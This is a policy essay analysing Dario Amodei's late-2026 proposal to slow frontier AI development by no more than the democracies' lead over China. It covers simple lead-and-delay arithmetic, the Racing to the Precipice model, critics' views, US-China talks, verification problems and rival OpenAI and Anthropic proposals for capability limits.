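Amodei says democracies should slow down by no more than their lead. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026), he still rejects a pause because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". He also describes the third step more narrowly, as talks with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls".

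The new essay also proposes a law that would bar a company from using a significantly better model to improve future models for 60 to 90 days after finishing it. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’, a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading on the news, so investors evidently didn't expect these steps to cost the company much.

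### How much delay does a lead buy?

Suppose, for illustration, that American labs are eight months ahead and cut their pace in half while Chinese labs continue at full speed. The gap then shrinks by half a month every month, so Chinese labs catch up after 16 months. By then, American labs have made eight months of progress instead of the 16 they would have made at full speed.

If China's pace stays the same, the total delay the Americans can gain before China catches up equals their lead, however much they slow down. With an eight-month lead, stopping completely gives them eight months of delay, after which China draws level. Slowing down less spreads the same delay over a longer period.

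The lead lasts longer if Chinese progress depends on American progress. Suppose half of it comes from copying American work. When American labs go at half speed, there is half as much new work to copy, so Chinese labs drop to three-quarters of their usual pace. The gap then takes 32 months to close, and the delay doubles to 16 months.

| Chinese progress | American pace | China draws level after | Delay gained by then |
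|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed, no copying | Three-quarters | 32 months | 8 months |
| Full speed, no copying | Half | 16 months | 8 months |
| Full speed, no copying | Stopped | 8 months | 8 months |
| Half from copying | Half | 32 months | 16 months |
| Half from copying | Stopped | 16 months | 16 months |
| Copying blocked, so half speed | Half | Never | 6 months for every year |

Anthropic has often argued that copying is important to China's AI progress. *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) reports that in July the company was telling officials that Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap through distillation. Tarun Chhabra puts the American lead without distillation at around 18 months. If the company is right, slowing down is less risky than it looks, because much of China's pace has depended on the progress of American labs.

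The table's last row supports combining pacing with export controls, as Amodei does. If the United States could block copying, it could go at half speed indefinitely and stay eight months ahead.

The doubling to 16 months is probably too optimistic. When a slowdown began, Chinese labs would still have eight months of existing American work to copy, so it might not slow them for some time. They could also replace some of the copying with their own research. American secrecy would make copying harder, but it would also make it harder for outsiders to check that American labs are slowing down.

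Amodei thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the risk. By his own condition, democracies acting alone can't get that much time from a lead of two to nine months unless copying matters a great deal or the controls work much better than they have so far. He also says coordinated pacing would not sacrifice the American lead, but slowing down by the whole allowance would use up that lead. For the US to delay by a year or two and stay ahead, China would have to slow down too, willingly or not.

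### Does a large lead make caution more likely?

Anthropic argues that a large lead gives developers time to be careful. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman built a simple mathematical model of how careful developers choose to be in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is set by chance, and each chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score builds the AI, and the chance that this goes well equals that team's safety level.

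Each team values its own success at 1 and a catastrophe at 0. A rival's success is worth 1 minus the "enmity" between the teams. At an enmity of 0, a team doesn't mind who wins as long as the AI is safe, while at 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a catastrophe.

Suppose everyone knows everyone's capability, and the leader chooses safety *s*. To overtake, the runner-up must choose a safety level lower than *s* by at least the size of the lead, so its chance of winning without a catastrophe is at most *s* minus the lead. If it doesn't overtake, its expected payoff is (1 − enmity) × *s*. The leader can therefore choose a safety level as high as its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1, without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.4 and enmity of 1, the leader chooses safety of 0.4, and there is a 60% chance of catastrophe. If enmity is 0.5, the leader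 can choose 0.8, and the chance falls to 20%.

More rivals usually make the race more dangerous, because the best two teams are likely to be closer together. More information can also make it more dangerous, since a team that knows it is just ahead or just behind knows that cutting a little safety could decide the race. The following figures come from working through the model with enmity of 1 and capabilities spread evenly between 0 and 2.

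| What each team knows | Chance of catastrophe, two teams | Chance of catastrophe, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

These patterns don't always hold. For instance, when the teams care little about losing, extra rivals can slightly lower the risk, because the best of five teams tends to be more capable than the best of two and can take more precautions.

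The model supports Anthropic's claim that a larger lead allows more caution, but only the lead over the nearest rival counts. Anthropic's nearest rival is another American company, OpenAI, whose GPT-5.5 came close to matching Mythos at hacking within about a month. An eight-month lead over China gives Anthropic little room for caution as long as OpenAI is a few weeks behind. The model therefore implies that Amodei's second step, coordination among companies in democracies, matters more than the size of the national lead.

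In the model, halving enmity also has the same effect on the leader's safety as doubling the lead. People who describe a Chinese lead as the end of freedom therefore make a cautious race harder, at least if Chinese and American developers come to fear each other's lead that much. They may still be right, and nobody should change their view of the CCP just to improve a model's result.

The model simplifies a good deal. It assumes one race with one winner, and a leader that wants to be as safe as its lead allows. Recent history gives little support to the second assumption. The American lead on the British institute's hacking tests was larger for most of 2025 than it was by July 2026, yet American companies kept going as fast as they could. A lead gives companies room to be cautious, but they may prefer to use it to win customers.

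### Too much slowing, or too little?

On 8 September, Bessent responded to calls for a pause by saying, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted by the Center for American Progress). After meeting Xi Jinping later that month, Trump said of advanced AI regulation that he would "leave it exactly where it is" and named the Justice Department as the main guardrail (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*). The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

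Bessent's reply is effective against proposals for an indefinite pause that only Americans observe. It is less effective against Amodei, who also rejects such a pause and wants any slowdown to end before China gets ahead.

Opponents such as Mike Johnson see even a limited slowdown as a gift to China, and there is a good argument for this view. A lead is most valuable when the models are most dangerous, because the country that is ahead can then stop to fix a problem. If the United States uses up eight months of its lead now, it may be level with China by then and have no time to stop. This is a reason to save most of the lead for later, but relying on recognising the right moment is risky, and companies that have never slowed down may not know how to do it in a crisis.

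Other critics think Amodei's plan asks for far too little. Eli Lifland, of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimates the effect of the proposed waiting periods in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). A 14-day wait, applied throughout the period in which AI takes over AI research, would delay the full automation of that research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the first by about two months and the second by three and a half to five months. The six-week pretraining delay would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks his model slightly underestimates this delay. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty.

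Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour, and he wants the driver to stop. He first took the September plan as an offer to slow to 50, but after reading about the 14 days he thinks 85 is more accurate.

Lifland's figures suggest that competition with OpenAI and Google is a more likely reason for Anthropic's small slowdown than fear of China. Even a two-month lead over China would leave room for a delay of two to four weeks, but a company that waits longer than its American rivals loses ground to them at once. The proposed law would address this by making every American company wait, though its estimated delay of two to five months would use up much more of the national lead.

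Lifland's main objection is that making superintelligence safe will probably take many years, and the United States is nowhere near that far ahead. If so, Amodei's condition rules out any slowdown long enough to work, unless China agrees to one. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. But if the CCP seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume development "as slowly as possible without losing to China". So even some of Amodei's critics accept his condition as a last resort, but they disagree with him about whether to apply it before or after a serious attempt at a deal.

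Bauschard also agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but he finds the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. This matters for pacing because the more powerful AI becomes, the less a national lead protects anyone from losing control of it. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that rules for a closed group of states, such as Amodei's coalition, can't contain the risk of an engineered disease or an AI system that escapes control, because either would harm members and non-members alike.

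### What China wants, and how anyone could check

Before the September talks, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post setting out two principles that many analysts read as Beijing's conditions. The talks had to separate genuine security threats from technological competition, and the United States had to prove that any rules would bind its own companies. CCTV singled out Anthropic and asked why Washington didn't investigate such companies and subject them to outside audits before asking China to restrict its models.

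The Center for American Progress thinks the United States has mostly met the second condition. State attorneys general are investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier models from January 2028. That assessment is generous, because the federal testing framework is still secret and China cannot know whether it binds anyone. The first condition is harder to meet because Amodei treats export controls as a way to make pacing safe, while Beijing considers them an attempt to hold China back.

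The Center proposed five results for the talks:

- an "AI red phone" for urgent safety concerns;
- a shared definition of a genuine security threat that would require slowing down;
- a working group on how each side could use testing and restrictions to pace the frontier;
- a joint declaration that both countries should publish research on keeping AI under control;
- a joint statement by Trump and Xi on loss of control.

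It argues that the two governments don't need to trust each other for this. A rogue AI that caused chaos across China could threaten the CCP's rule, and the party probably worries most about an American lab rushing out a dangerous model. So the party has a selfish reason to want American labs to slow down. But it wouldn't necessarily slow its own labs, especially if it believes it has them under control.

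Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that China will never accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. He thinks the United States should be prepared to use "the threat of throttling" to get a mutual deal. China's refusal would be a serious problem for Amodei, who would let democracies slow down only while they remain ahead. A threat also works only if the other side can escape it by agreeing, and Amodei wants to keep the export controls in place during the talks. A deal China might sign would probably have to let it catch up at some agreed level of capability, or give it something else of comparable value.

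Any deal would also need verification. Within the United States, Amodei relies on the embedded evaluators. The same approach would require China to let foreigners, or people whom foreigners trust, work inside its labs. American companies would have to do the same for China, which could expose the methods that keep them ahead. Inspectors could more easily count chips and measure electricity. Satellite images can reveal a huge data centre, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

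A waiting period is particularly hard to check from outside, because it restricts what a company does with a model it already has. A cap on the compute used for AI research would be easier to verify, and Lifland prefers one. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* that Amodei suggested such a cap in September but now prefers to block models that reach certain capabilities without matching improvements in safety, because this rewards companies for making their models safer. That may be the better rule for American companies under an American regulator, but it would be much harder to agree on with China, since both governments would have to accept the same tests of capability and safety.

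### What the talks produced

Trump and Xi met in Washington for three days in late September. Their governments agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a dialogue on AI in November, but made no major breakthroughs, Wu (2026) reports in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said they had also agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said there had been "no specific new AI developments".

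ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) points out that the dialogue Bessent described before the next summit included no commitment to slow development. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that neither government had said who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

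Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Trump said they had discussed superintelligence but not its definition (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI*, 2026). During the same visit, Trump opposed global rules that might constrain AI, while Xi called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

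The new American rule on renting chips to Chinese companies took effect the day they met. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the new curbs to test the détente.

Of the Center's five proposals, the red phone has come closest to being carried out. The two governments have announced no definition of a security threat and no plan for pacing. The talks disprove the claim that China won't discuss AI safety at all, but not Bessent's claim that it won't pause. They could hardly have tested that claim, because Trump didn't want new limits either. As long as the United States refuses limits, Xi can call for human control without having to accept any himself.

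### OpenAI's limits and Anthropic's reply

On 30 November, the day of Amodei's second essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may surpass people, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). The limits could rise as safety methods improve and people become more capable. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future. According to *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* (Faisal, 2026), they argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned AI if it were vastly beyond their understanding.

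A limit needs a measure, and *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which Pachocki had published eight days earlier, suggested perplexity. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about what comes next as if it were choosing between ten equally likely options. Pachocki published OpenAI's figures, though he acknowledged that they would give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stood.

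Jared Kaplan of Anthropic answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work on shared measures, but argued that a limit based on perplexity would miss much of what makes models capable. Developers measure perplexity after pretraining, then teach the model to write code and solve scientific problems through reinforcement learning, in which it practises tasks and learns from the results. A limit on perplexity alone would be easy to game and would push labs to do more of this later training.

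In the *Racing to the Precipice* model, publishing such figures could increase the danger by showing each company how close its rivals are. But the teams in that model can't make agreements, and real companies can't keep an agreement on limits without a common measure. Publishing the figures is probably worth the risk if an agreement follows, but otherwise it may do harm.

Neither company's proposal gives authoritarian states a reason to comply. Altman and Brockman want "every frontier lab" to make their commitment, which would in principle include Chinese labs. But their statement gives governments no role and has no means of enforcement, as Parekh points out. Kaplan wants to avoid self-improvement without human oversight, wherever it happens. Amodei at least says what democracies should do if China refuses, although his answer limits how long they can wait.

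A perplexity limit would also work poorly for Chinese labs in particular. A lab that distils American models can give its own models abilities after pretraining that perplexity doesn't capture, so they could be more dangerous than their perplexity suggests. If American labs paused at a fixed limit for longer than their lead, Chinese labs would reach it too. The Americans would then have to trust China to stop there, or resume development before their safeguards were ready.
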